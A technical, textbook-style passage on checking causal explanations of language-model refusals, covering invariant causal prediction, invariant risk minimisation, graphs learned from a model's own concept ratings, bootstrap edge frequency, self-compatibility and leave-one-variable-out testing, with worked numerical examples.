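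Authors might copy a standard list of assumptions into every paper without thinking about it, so the requirement to test one of them is the most valuable part. For example, researchers studying a refusal circuit could state their assumption that no other set of heads is sufficient, then repeat the search with the original heads excluded. If they found a second circuit, they could no longer claim to have found *the* refusal circuit, but they could still report that each circuit is enough to make the model refuse.

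## Can invariance across distributions replace a reference graph?

More varied data can separate explanations that one dataset cannot, such as refusal because a request is harmful and refusal because it contains violent words. Invariance-based methods use such data to test whether a relation stays the same across several environments, meaning data distributions such as prompt families or domains. Under fairly demanding assumptions, these methods can identify direct causes of refusal without a reference graph.

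### Why a direct cause keeps its effect

In a causal graph, each variable has its own rule for computing it from its direct causes, and changing one rule does not change the others. Statisticians call this modularity or autonomy. So if perceived harm directly affects refusal, the effect should persist when there is a change in how often harmful prompts occur, what they are about or how people word them.

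Other relations can change between distributions. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the prompts it classifies as harmful and 5% of the rest, and that violent words affect refusal only through this classification. On a crime forum, the model classifies 80% of the prompts that contain a violent word as harmful, so it refuses 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73% of them. On a software help site, where people ask how to kill processes, it classifies only 10% of such prompts as harmful and refuses 13.5% of them.

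The refusal rate for prompts with violent words falls from 73% on one site to 13.5% on the other, while the rate for prompts perceived as harmful is 90% on both. Violent words may still be an indirect cause, since they can affect whether the model perceives harm. But the other words in the prompt can also affect this, and they differ between the sites.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this property into a statistical procedure. They start with an outcome *Y*, such as a refusal score, and a list of candidate causes *X*. A subset *S* of the candidates is invariant if

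$$P(Y^e \mid X_S^e = x) = P(Y^f \mid X_S^f = x) \quad \text{for all environments } e \text{ and } f$$

In words, once we know the values of the variables in *S*, learning which environment a prompt came from tells us nothing more about the refusal score. The procedure has three steps:

1. List every subset of the candidates, including the empty set.
2. Test each subset for invariance. A quick version fits one linear regression of *Y* on the subset, using the data from all environments, and rejects the subset if the errors have a different mean or variance in different environments.
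3. Return the variables that appear in every subset that survived.

The last step is needed because several subsets often pass, including some that contain variables with no effect on the outcome. Every invariant explanation must include the variables that appear in all the passing subsets.

Let *S*\* be the set of direct causes, *Ŝ* the set that the procedure returns, and α the significance level of each test. The guarantee is

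$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

So at α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that everything returned is a direct cause. This is because *S*\* is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test doesn't reject it, *S*\* is one of the sets intersected, so the result contains only members of *S*\*. Mistakes about the other subsets don't affect this guarantee, however many there are.

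The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- **No environment changes the rule for *Y*.** The effect of the direct causes and the distribution of the remaining noise are the same everywhere.
- **Hidden causes stay in the background.** Any unrecorded cause of *Y* must be unrelated to the recorded direct causes and have the same distribution in every environment.
- **The statistical test suits the data.** The quick version assumes that the relation is linear, for example.

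The guarantee does not ensure that the procedure will find all the causes, or any of them, because returning the empty set always satisfies it. With little data, the tests reject few subsets, so the intersection shrinks and the procedure tends to return the empty set.

Researchers who use invariance informally often take one favoured explanation, compare it across two prompt families, and count the lack of a significant difference as support. With few enough prompts, almost any explanation would pass this test. A claim of invariance should therefore come with evidence that the test could have detected a difference, such as a rival explanation that it rejected.

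### A worked example

In an invented example, let *X*<sub>1</sub> be how harmful a model perceives a prompt to be, *Y* the refusal score, and *X*<sub>2</sub> a rating of how apologetic the reply is. Suppose *Y* = *X*<sub>1</sub> + noise and *X*<sub>2</sub> = *Y* + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. Perceived harm then causes refusal, which causes the apologetic tone.

Environment A contains everyday prompts, and *X*<sub>1</sub> has variance 1. Environment B mixes harmless prompts with very dangerous ones, and *X*<sub>1</sub> has variance 4. Environment C is like A, except that the noise in *X*<sub>2</sub> has variance 3, perhaps because the operator asks for a wider range of tones in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The table gives the best regression coefficients for each subset and the variance of the remaining error.

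| Predictors of *Y* | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 | error 2 |
| *X*<sub>1</sub> | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 1 |
| *X*<sub>2</sub> | slope 2/3, error 0.67 | slope 5/6, error 0.83 | slope 0.4, error 1.2 |
| *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | slopes 0.75 and 0.25, error 0.75 |

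Suppose first that the researcher has only A and B. The empty set fails, because the refusal score varies more in B. *X*<sub>2</sub> alone also fails, because its slope (the covariance of *X*<sub>2</sub> and *Y* divided by the variance of *X*<sub>2</sub>) changes from 2/3 in A to 5/6 in B. *X*<sub>1</sub> alone passes, as it should.

The pair also passes, even though *X*<sub>2</sub> is an effect of refusal. *X*<sub>2</sub> helps predict *Y* because it reveals part of the noise in *Y*. The difference *X*<sub>2</sub> − *X*<sub>1</sub> is the sum of two noise terms of equal variance, so the best guess is that half of it came from the noise in *Y*. That calculation doesn't involve the variance of *X*<sub>1</sub>, which is the only thing that differs between A and B.

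Someone who chose the invariant model with the smallest error would choose the pair {*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>}, and might conclude that an apologetic tone helps cause refusal. The intersection of {*X*<sub>1</sub>} and {*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>} contains only *X*<sub>1</sub>, which is correct. The pair is no longer invariant once environment C is added, because the noise in *Y* accounts for only a quarter of the difference there and the coefficients move to 0.75 and 0.25.

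Now suppose the researcher has only environments A and C, in which *X*<sub>1</sub> has the same variance. The refusal score has variance 2 in both, so the empty set passes. This makes the intersection of the passing sets empty, and the procedure identifies no causes, although *X*<sub>1</sub> is still the only cause of refusal.

With only one environment, the procedure finds no causes, because there is nothing to compare. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes it could find with unlimited data. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that it can find every direct cause if, for each variable other than the outcome, there is an environment where an intervention on that variable alone changes its average value. In some graphs, one intervention on the right variable is enough.

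### Results on real data

Biologists can sometimes check these claims by experiment. Peters and colleagues used data on yeast in which other researchers had deleted 1,479 genes, one per strain. If the procedure concluded that gene A affects gene B, they could look at what happened to B in the strain without A, which they had left out of the analysis.

Six of the procedure's eight claims that could be checked this way were correct, whereas random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. None of the four other methods got more than two of its top eight right. This is impressive, though the deletions could confirm only that one gene influences another, possibly through a third. Eight claims is also few for data on 6,170 genes.

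The success rate depended on Peters and colleagues making no claim about a gene unless at least one subset fitted the data reasonably well. When they relaxed this requirement, the procedure made 21 claims, and only 9 were correct.

They also studied which American teenagers go on to get a degree, using distance from a college to define two environments. Of 8,192 subsets of the recorded variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two variables had an effect distinguishable from zero across all of them: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree. Nobody can check this result against a correct answer, but it shows that when an equivalence class is large, the method can report what the explanations share without choosing between them.

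The invariance procedure examines every subset of the candidate causes, and the number of subsets doubles with each added candidate. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* that exhaustive methods took over half an hour with 25 variables, which have about 34 million subsets. An exhaustive search is therefore infeasible for a language model's thousands of components.

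For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first reduced the candidates to ten per gene, which risked discarding a real cause. Wang and colleagues avoid the search by turning the problem into an optimisation that gradient descent can solve. They prove that two environments can be enough, whatever the number of variables, but the proof covers only linear models and environments that differ by disturbances added to the candidate causes.

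### Choosing environments for a language model

For a language model, an environment could be a prompt family, a language, a persona, or a subject such as chemistry or law. Each choice varies some factors and leaves others fixed. If a researcher compares chemistry prompts with law prompts but writes them all in English, an explanation based on English keywords could pass in both. Adding more subjects in English wouldn't reveal that the explanation relies on the language, but adding prompts in Swahili might.

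Researchers have no general method for choosing environments. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who found no "golden recipe" for this choice in the social sciences, and he regards this as a central obstacle in machine learning too. In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) observe that when nobody knows the causal model, the choice of environments defines which correlations count as spurious.

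Their example is a model that fills the gap in "\_\_\_ is the best doctor" with "he" much more often than "she". If every source of text associates doctors with men, that association is invariant, and it becomes unstable only if someone adds an environment without it. Whether a relation is invariant therefore depends partly on what the researcher chose to vary, so a researcher who calls a relation invariant should report that choice.

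Peters and colleagues allow researchers to divide a single dataset into environments, provided that they don't divide it by the outcome or by anything the outcome affects. Distance from a college is acceptable because it comes before the degree. Sorting prompts by the length of the model's reply would break this rule, since refusals are usually short. The group with short replies would then have a higher refusal rate at the same level of perceived harm, and the test could reject perceived harm even if it were the only cause.

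Activations inside a network pose a further difficulty as candidate causes. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the complete set of activations at layer 10 determines the refusal score in the same way in every environment, and so does the complete set at layer 20. Both sets are invariant, but they share no variables, so their intersection is empty. New prompts can't distinguish between them, because prompts don't alter the steps between the two layers.

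Activation patching can distinguish between two layers that both predict refusal. If a researcher overwrites the activations at layer 15 with values from other prompts, layer 10 no longer predicts refusal as it did before, while layer 20 still does. Runs with patched activations are therefore a valuable kind of environment. The ability to overwrite activations is one of the main advantages of studying a network instead of a yeast cell, and researchers who vary only the prompts give it up.

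An explanation with a few meaningful variables has the opposite problem. For example, perceived harm doesn't exactly determine the refusal score, and the remaining variation, treated as noise, comes from the rest of the network. This noise may be distributed differently in Swahili than in English, even though the weights are the same.

### When the true causes fail the test

An environment may change the rule that determines the outcome. For example, a researcher might compare a chat model with the same model before its safety training, or use a system prompt that forbids any discussion of animals. Perceived harm would then relate to refusal differently in the two environments, and the test would reject perceived harm. If researchers suspect that this has happened in at most a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset that is invariant across all but that many environments.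 Researchers do not need to know which environments changed the rule.

Hidden causes can also make an invariance test reject a true direct cause. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference in the Presence of Discrete Latent Variables* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) considers an outcome *Y* = *X*<sub>1</sub> + *H* + noise, where *H* is unrecorded and its average changes. Suppose *Y* is a refusal score and *H* is the influence of earlier turns in a conversation, averaging 0 in one-question chats and 2 in long ones. At *X*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the average refusal score is 1 in the short chats and 3 in the long ones. The test rejects {*X*<sub>1</sub>}, although *X*<sub>1</sub> is a direct cause with the same effect in both.

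Researchers must restrict the kind of hidden variable they allow for. Christiansen and Peters point out that a hidden variable with a different value for each data point could account for any difference between environments, so every subset would pass. Unrestricted alignment maps had much the same problem, since they gave 100% IIA to any algorithm. Christiansen and Peters avoid it by assuming that the hidden variable takes only a few values.

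A hidden common cause of the outcome and one of its recorded causes is more dangerous, because the procedure may return the wrong variable. Peters and colleagues give an example in which it returns an indirect cause and misses the direct one. They also prove that everything the procedure can identify is at least an indirect cause, under the causal faithfulness assumption (roughly, that variables are independent only when the graph's structure makes them so). In the refusal example, that would still exclude the apologetic tone.

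A model might also use different mechanisms in different contexts. For example, it might refuse ordinary requests because it perceives harm, but refuse requests for code because they contain certain keywords. No single rule based on perceived harm would cover both. If the procedure returns nothing, the researcher should check which subsets passed. If the empty set passed, the environments were too similar to reveal anything. If every subset failed, either the list of candidates is missing something important or no single rule exists.

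Two extensions partly deal with this case. Christiansen and Peters assume that a hidden state determines which of a few regression models each data point follows. The models must be the same in every environment, but the proportion of data points following each can differ, so the network could use the keyword rule on 90% of code prompts and 5% of other prompts. This seems a natural description of a network with two routes to refusal.

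In *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, Mey and Castro (2024) instead let the strength of each effect differ between environments. Perceived harm could have a slope of 1 in English and 0.5 in Welsh. The causal structure and the distribution of the noise must stay fixed, and they admit that the noise condition is arguably their strongest assumption. If the model also refused more erratically in Welsh, their method could reject the true causes. They define the causes as every variable that affects the outcome in at least one environment, so the result wouldn't show which mechanism the model uses in each environment.

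### Invariant risk minimisation

All these methods need a list of named candidate causes. For a language model, nobody knows which variables should be on it. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns the variables from raw data. It trains a feature map φ, which turns an input into features, together with a classifier *w*, which makes a prediction from them. The objective is

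$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \phi) \text{ for every } e$$

where *R*<sup>e</sup> is the average error in environment *e*. The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the features. Suppose φ extracts perceived harm and the presence of violent words. If the best classifier for the crime forum gives more weight to violent words than the best one for the help site, φ violates the constraint, and training has to find other features.

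This problem is very hard to solve exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty equal to the squared gradient of each environment's error with respect to *w*. The penalty is zero when no small change to the classifier would reduce the error in any environment.

IRM checks less than Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction does, so it tolerates more variation in the outcome's noise. Lopez-Paz repeats an example from the original paper in which *X*<sub>1</sub> causes *Y* and *Y* causes *X*<sub>2</sub>, as in the refusal example, but the noise in *Y* also differs between environments. The slope on *X*<sub>1</sub> is always 1, so IRM can accept the regression on *X*<sub>1</sub>, but invariant causal prediction would reject it because the error variance changes.

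IRM minimizes error over the feature maps that satisfy its constraint, instead of taking an intersection. In environments A and B above, both *X*<sub>1</sub> alone and the pair satisfy the constraint, and the pair has half the error. IRM would therefore use the apologetic tone to predict refusal. This is reasonable for prediction in environments like A and B, but wrong as an account of what causes refusal. With environment C added, a linear version would have to use *X*<sub>1</sub> alone.

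*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many environments this kind of correction can require. In its setting, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation between the label and the other features, called environmental features, varies. When the features combine linearly to produce the data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant one.

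Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so this failure is a form of non-identifiability, and more prompts from the same families wouldn't fix it. They expect complex data to have far more environmental features than environments. That is surely true of prompts, which differ in length, tone, topic, spelling and many other features, while a typical study might compare five or ten prompt families.

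When the features combine in nonlinear ways, there is provably a predictor that scores almost perfectly on the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training distribution. In sufficiently different environments, however, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental correlations reverse. The proof doesn't show that training usually finds such a predictor, but a good score on the training environments can't rule one out.

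Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical linear form of IRM can miss natural invariances even in simpler problems that closely follow its motivating examples. It can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. They trace these failures to a large gap between the linear form and the full nonlinear objective. They also describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling, which matters for anyone with a few hundred prompts per environment.

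However, Peyrard and colleagues had some success with language models using a variant of IRM. In their variant, each environment has its own output layer, and the environments take turns updating the model. In one experiment, they continued training two small models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on both clean Wikipedia articles and ones with the web page code left in. They then measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts missing words, on clean text. DistilBERT scored 4.43 with their method and 4.71 with ordinary training, while RoBERTa scored 3.66 and 3.93.

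Another experiment used two environments that differed only in how the text used gendered words. The method reduced gender bias more than ordinary training did, but this advantage disappeared when the environments were nearly equal in size, probably because the opposite patterns then cancelled out in the combined data anyway.

These results are encouraging for training, but Peyrard and colleagues built the environments around a correlation they already knew they wanted to remove. Someone trying to explain why a model refuses requests doesn't know which correlations are misleading. Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, now accepts that there was limited evidence that it was better than ordinary training.

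### Environments that the model writes itself

Lopez-Paz nevertheless thinks invariance may work better with language models. He argues more broadly that these models learn what is probable in their training text, which differs from what is true. Repeating "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough would make it probable. People believe the capital is Paris because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all agree on it, and he proposes testing a model's answers for this kind of agreement.

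The model would first list perspectives or irrelevant factors that could change the answer to a question. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The model would then answer from each perspective and extract what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, it should decline to answer. The context changes each time, unlike when a model answers the same question many times and takes a majority vote.

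He expects this to succeed where IRM struggled because a language model can write out its reasoning. When a classifier labels a photograph "waterbird", the label doesn't show whether it used the bird or the water behind it, but a written chain of reasoning might mention the water. He acknowledges that this holds only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. For anyone investigating mechanisms, that assumes much of what they want to find out. He also only sketches the procedure and doesn't test it experimentally.

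Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the final answer can be only as good as the range of perspectives the model produces as environments, and that requiring agreement across too many of them may leave only a vacuous statement. More importantly, he concedes that different contexts given to one model are not independent sources. They can expose effects of framing, but not errors that run through all of the model's training text.

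His proposal concerns facts about the world, but the concession is even more serious for questions about the model itself. Suppose we ask a chat model why it refuses to explain how to poison a dog, and have it answer as a lawyer, a vet and an engineer. If all three answers mention harm to the animal, that may be because such explanations of refusals are common in the training text. The shared training is then a common cause of all three answers, and changing the persona doesn't vary it.

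For errors of this kind, he recommends environments drawn from other models, retrieved documents or experiments. Other models and documents may help settle factual questions such as the capital of France, but they are unlikely to contain much about why this particular model refused. Experiments are more promising. A researcher could test the model-generated hypothesis that perceived harm causes the refusal by patching the activations thought to represent perceived harm and checking whether the refusal rate changes by the same amount across prompt families chosen without the model's input.

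## How is a causal graph of a model's behaviour checked when it was learned from data?

Invariance methods look for the direct causes of one outcome, such as refusal. Causal discovery algorithms try to learn a whole graph from data, including the arrows between the causes. Many test which variables become unrelated once we know the values of others. Suppose violent words and refusal are correlated across all prompts, but not among prompts that the model perceives as equally harmful. Such an algorithm then draws no direct arrow between violent words and refusal.

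Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data usually return a graph even when their assumptions are false. Researchers therefore check whether the graph predicts the data, whether it is stable, and whether graphs learned from different variables contradict each other. If they can intervene on the variables, they can also test individual arrows directly.

### Learning a graph from a model's own ratings

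*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* applies causal discovery to concepts that the model itself proposes. For refusal, its method would work as follows:

1. The model decides whether to refuse or answer each prompt in a dataset. The graph has to explain these decisions.
2. The model compares refused and answered prompts in small batches and proposes concepts that distinguish them, such as "harm to an animal". It then rates every prompt on each concept by stating which decisions the concept supports: refusing, answering, both or neither. The method drops concepts that rarely favour one decision over the other, and keeps at most five.
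3. The model rewrites the prompts to create combinations of ratings that are missing from the original dataset.
4. An algorithm called σ-CG learns a graph from the ratings and decisions. It allows cycles, in which concepts affect each other.

The model rewrites prompts in chains of 11 steps, and each step tries to change every concept once. For example, we might ask it to rewrite "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" so that the harm concept supports refusal less, and it might write "How do I calm my neighbour's dog?" The model then rates the new prompt. The method accepts the rewrite if the harm rating has changed as requested and no more than one or two other ratings have changed. Otherwise, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts.

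Allowing other ratings to change could create misleading arrows. If the model tends to remove rude words whenever it removes harm, its edits will make rudeness and harm correlated in the new data. The algorithm cannot distinguish whether this correlation affects decisions about refusal.

The researchers studied Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B on three tasks: diagnosing an illness from a patient's description, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and choosing the better of two replies to a question. For the last task, they learned a separate graph for each question, because what makes a reply good depends on the question.

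Swapping the order of the two replies changed the model's choice in over 30% of cases, so each pair was shown in both orders. This keeps order from distorting the arrows in the graphs. However, the graphs explain the model's choice through concepts such as clarity and practicality, and leave out order even though it is a known cause.

### Predicting each variable from its parents

The researchers tested the graphs by prediction, reasoning that a variable's parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it) should predict it better than other concepts do. They fitted a logistic regression on the parents and compared its accuracy with that of a regression on each set of concepts that left out at least one parent.

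The table gives the results for predicting the model's decision. Each cell shows the parents' accuracy, the average accuracy of the rival sets, and how often the parents ranked in the top three.

| Model | Diagnosis | Sentiment | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67, 0.61, 100% | 0.80, 0.77, 80% | 0.79, 0.74, 57.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67, 0.59, 100% | 0.84, 0.78, 100% | 0.83, 0.78, 53% |
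| Qwen3-14B | 0.63, 0.56, 50% | 0.80, 0.75, 80% | 0.64, 0.62, 64.4% |

Chance alone would put the parents in the top three about 12% of the time. The researchers also predicted each concept from its own parents. Across both kinds of prediction, the parents beat the average rival in all 18 comparisons, by 1 to 11 percentage points.

Outperforming the average rival set is easy, because many of the rival sets contain only one or two concepts. The top-three rates are more informative, and they are well above chance. The researchers say in an appendix that rival sets sometimes tied with the parents but never beat them. This is hard to reconcile with a top-three rate of 50% unless ties were common.

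The comparison also favours graphs with too many arrows. If a graph has an arrow from every concept to the decision, every rival set has fewer predictors than the parents, so the parents will usually predict the decision better, even if half of the arrows are wrong. Missing arrows are hard to detect too, because the researchers excluded all sets that add one more concept to the parents. If such a set greatly improved the prediction, that would suggest the graph had left out a cause.

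On the diagnosis task, the parents predict the model's diagnosis only about two thirds of the time, where chance is one third. This is surprisingly low, because each rating already records which illnesses a symptom supports. The regression may be too simple to combine the ratings as the model does. Or the diagnosis may depend on parts of the text that none of the concepts capture, which would contradict the method's assumption that the text affects the decision only through the concepts.

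### When the best predictors are not the causes

The prediction test assumes that a variable's parents are its best predictors, which is often false. In a graph without cycles or hidden common causes, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know the values of these variables, no other variable in the graph improves the prediction.

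An effect of a variable can predict it better than a cause does. In environment A of the previous section's worked example, apologetic tone was an effect of refusal, but it predicted refusal with less error than perceived harm, the cause. A researcher who took the best single predictor as the parent would wrongly draw the arrow from tone to refusal.

Knowing the other causes of an effect helps with prediction because it makes the effect easier to interpret. Suppose the system prompt sometimes includes an instruction to be very polite. An apologetic reply is weaker evidence of refusal when that instruction is present. The instruction therefore helps to predict refusal once we know the reply's tone, although it neither causes refusal nor results from it.

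The method avoids this problem for the model's decision because it forbids arrows out of the decision. The Markov blanket of a variable with no effects contains only its parents, so the correct parents should predict the decision at least as well as any other set of concepts, given enough data and a suitable regression. But the rule sets the direction of the arrows, and the prediction test does not confirm that direction.

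Hidden common causes can still make the test give the wrong result. For example, the word "throbbing" might directly make a model more likely to diagnose migraine and also raise its rating for light sensitivity. The rating would then predict the diagnosis without affecting it.

The problem remains for the concepts. If the model's rating of fever affects its rating of fatigue, fatigue will help to predict fever, and a regression that includes it could beat one that uses only fever's true parents. A graph with some arrows reversed could therefore beat the correct graph. The parents of concepts ranked in the top three 77% to 98% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. This suggests that σ-CG finds strong associations between concepts, but it provides little evidence about their direction.

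### Convergence and stability

The researchers also checked whether the rewriting had gone on long enough. After each batch of new texts, they measured how much the distribution of rating combinations had changed. This change shrinks as data accumulates, even if the chains keep finding new combinations, because each batch is a smaller share of the total. The researchers therefore compared it with two extremes, one in which every new text has a combination never seen before and one in which new texts only repeat existing combinations. The measured change started near the first extreme and moved towards the second.

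This is reasonable evidence that the chains had stopped finding much new. It doesn't show that the texts are representative of what users write, or that the graph is correct.

To test stability, the researchers learned graphs at several stages of the rewriting. At each stage, they ran σ-CG on ten random subsets, each with 80% of the data, and kept the arrows that appeared in at least five of the ten graphs. They then counted the arrows that differed between stages (the structural Hamming distance).

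In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, the distance between successive graphs fell to zero for Gemini and Qwen but levelled off slightly above zero for GPT-OSS. The main text presents the fall to zero as the general result, while the GPT-OSS result is in the appendix. The researchers ran this test only on the diagnosis and sentiment tasks.

Accumulating data also makes the stability test easier to pass. A graph learned from 100 chains shares 90% of its data with a graph learned from the first 90, so the two should be similar even if both are wrong. The researchers corrected for this when they measured convergence, but not when they compared graphs. Comparing graphs learned from two separate sets of chains would be a stricter test.

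They also ran the concept extraction only once, and acknowledge that different batches might have produced different concepts. The stability of the arrows therefore depends on a list of concepts that may not be stable itself.

### What the diagnosis task adds

The diagnosis task uses synthetic patient descriptions, so the causal graph that generated them is known. All three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two also proposed fatigue. The researchers report that these match the symptoms in the generating graph. For the film reviews, each model proposed a rather different list.

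The models found variables that distinguish the texts, which supports the extraction step. The researchers don't report how many arrows in the learned graph match the generating graph. Such a score would also be hard to interpret, because the generating graph describes how the patient descriptions were produced, while the learned graph is supposed to describe how a model processes them. If a model's diagnosis didn't depend on fever, its graph should have no arrow from fever to diagnosis, whatever the generating graph contained. The synthetic task can therefore be used to check the extracted concepts, but not the model's reasoning.

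The three models' graphs had similar concepts but different arrows, and the researchers conclude that the models reason differently. That may be true, but before accepting it we would need to know how much two graphs of the same model differ when we repeat the whole procedure from scratch.

Adding the rewritten texts to the training data generally helped regressions predict the decision and the concepts better than training on the original texts alone, except for some concepts in Gemini's diagnosis task. But the test texts came from the same kind of rewriting, which favours regressions trained on rewritten texts.

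### Bootstrap edge frequency

A common check in causal discovery is to see how often each arrow reappears when the data changes slightly. For a refusal graph learned from 1,000 rated prompts, the procedure would be:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the same causal discovery algorithm on this new dataset.
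3. Repeat this 200 times, and calculate the share of the 200 graphs that contain each arrow.

If the arrow "claims to be a vet → perceived harm" appears in 58 of the 200 graphs, its frequency is 29%. Its presence depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the dataset, so the data does not support a confident claim about it. The arrow could still be real, because a weak effect is easy to miss in 1,000 prompts. Counting each direction separately also shows whether an arrow's direction is stable. If it points one way in 55% of the graphs and the other way in 45%, the two variables are connected in every graph, but the direction is uncertain.

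An arrow that appears in 98% of resampled graphs does not necessarily have a 98% chance of being correct, because resampling leaves the algorithm's assumptions unchanged. If the algorithm assumes there are no hidden common causes, but one links two variables, it may draw the same false arrow between them in every graph. Using more prompts would only make it draw that arrow more consistently.

The vote over ten subsets described above is a weaker version of this check because it counts an arrow that appears five times the same as one that appears ten times. The subsets also overlap heavily, since each contains 80% of the data. A simple average varies across such subsets with only half the standard deviation it would have across entirely new samples, so graphs learned from them are likely to look too stable.

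Texts from the same chain of rewrites are often nearly identical. Resampling them individually treats them as independent evidence, which makes the graph's arrows look more certain than they are. Resampling whole chains would be better.

### Self-compatibility

Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Compatibility*, argue that a causal discovery algorithm should give consistent answers across different subsets of variables, as well as across different subsets of data. Their test has three steps:

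1. Run the algorithm on all the variables.
2. Run it again on several smaller, overlapping sets of variables.
3. Check whether one causal graph could account for all the results.

The following example is invented, but it has the same form as one of theirs. Suppose a model is more likely to refuse a request if it would harm someone, and also if the system prompt is strict. The variable Victim records whom the request would harm in the model's view: a person, an animal or nobody. The model refuses equally often whether the victim is a person or an animal. Prompts that mention a pet are no more likely to be harmful than others, but when they are, the victim is more often an animal. The correct graph is

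$$\text{Pet} \rightarrow \text{Victim} \rightarrow \text{Refusal} \leftarrow \text{Strict}$$

First, the researcher runs the algorithm on Strict, Victim and Refusal. Strict and Victim are each related to Refusal but not to each other. The usual interpretation is that two separate causes have a common effect, so the algorithm correctly returns Strict → Refusal ← Victim.

Next, the researcher runs it on Pet, Victim and Refusal. Pet and Refusal are unrelated, because mentioning a pet changes who would be harmed but not whether anyone would be. Both are related to Victim. The same reasoning gives Pet → Victim ← Refusal, which would mean that refusing a request changes the model's assessment of who would be harmed.

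The two graphs differ in the arrow between Victim and Refusal, so changing the victim would affect refusal according to the first graph but not the second.

Collecting more prompts wouldn't fix this, because Pet and Refusal are statistically unrelated. Both arrows would probably also appear in a high share of bootstrap resamples. The error comes from assuming causal faithfulness, which implies that Pet and Refusal should be statistically related because Pet affects Refusal through Victim.

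Faller and colleagues prove that if the algorithm's assumptions hold for every set of variables, its graphs will almost certainly be compatible with enough data. A contradiction between the graphs therefore shows that either an assumption is false or there is too little data, but it doesn't show which graph is wrong. The algorithm might return the correct graph for the full set of variables and fail only on a subset, although Faller and colleagues argue that we shouldn't trust it in that case.

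Leaving out a variable can change a correct graph, and the test has to allow for this. Without Victim, for instance, the path from Pet to Refusal becomes a direct arrow. One of their scores therefore removes the same variables from the full graph before comparing:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{SHD}\big(L(G, S_i),\, G_{S_i}\big)$$

Here *G* is the graph learned from all the variables, *G*<sub>S<sub>i</sub></sub> is the graph learned from subset *S*<sub>i</sub>, and *L*(*G*, *S*<sub>i</sub>) is the full graph after removing everything outside that subset. SHD is the structural Hamming distance, so κ is the average number of differences. A score of 0 means there were no contradictions.

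Some useless algorithms always pass this test. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by how unpredictable they are, draws an arrow from each variable to every later one, and adds a possible hidden common cause between every pair. Leaving out a variable doesn't change the order of the others, so the graphs never contradict each other. Sorting the variables alphabetically would also pass. A pass is therefore informative only if the algorithm made definite claims that could have contradicted each other.

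In simulations, the number of contradictions was a moderately good guide to accuracy. Faller and colleagues ran one algorithm on 100 datasets and found many contradictions, even though the datasets satisfied the algorithm's assumptions. Their score for contradictory predictions about interventions correlated at 0.52 with the number of errors in the graph, after adjusting for how densely connected the true graph was. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, it picked the more accurate graph for 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one for 28%. They acknowledge that they can't say what score is good enough.

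### Leave-one-variable-out testing

A contradiction between graphs is hard to interpret when some disagreement is normal. In *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025) instead use the graphs to predict something measurable, the relationship between two variables. They learn one graph without the first variable and another without the second, then make the prediction from both graphs.

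Take violent words, perceived harm and refusal, which formed a chain in the crime forum example of the previous section:

1. Leave out refusal. Suppose the algorithm returns violent words → perceived harm.
2. Leave out violent words. Suppose it returns perceived harm → refusal.
3. Combine the graphs. The full graph must be violent words → perceived harm → refusal. If violent words also affected refusal directly, they would be a hidden common cause in step 2, and the algorithm should have reported one.
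4. Predict the refusal rate for prompts with violent words. If *x* is the presence of violent words, *z* perceived harm and *y* refusal, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(y \mid z)\, P(z \mid x)$$

With the forum's figures from that example, the prediction is 73%.

5. Compare this with the actual refusal rate for those prompts, which the researcher had set aside.

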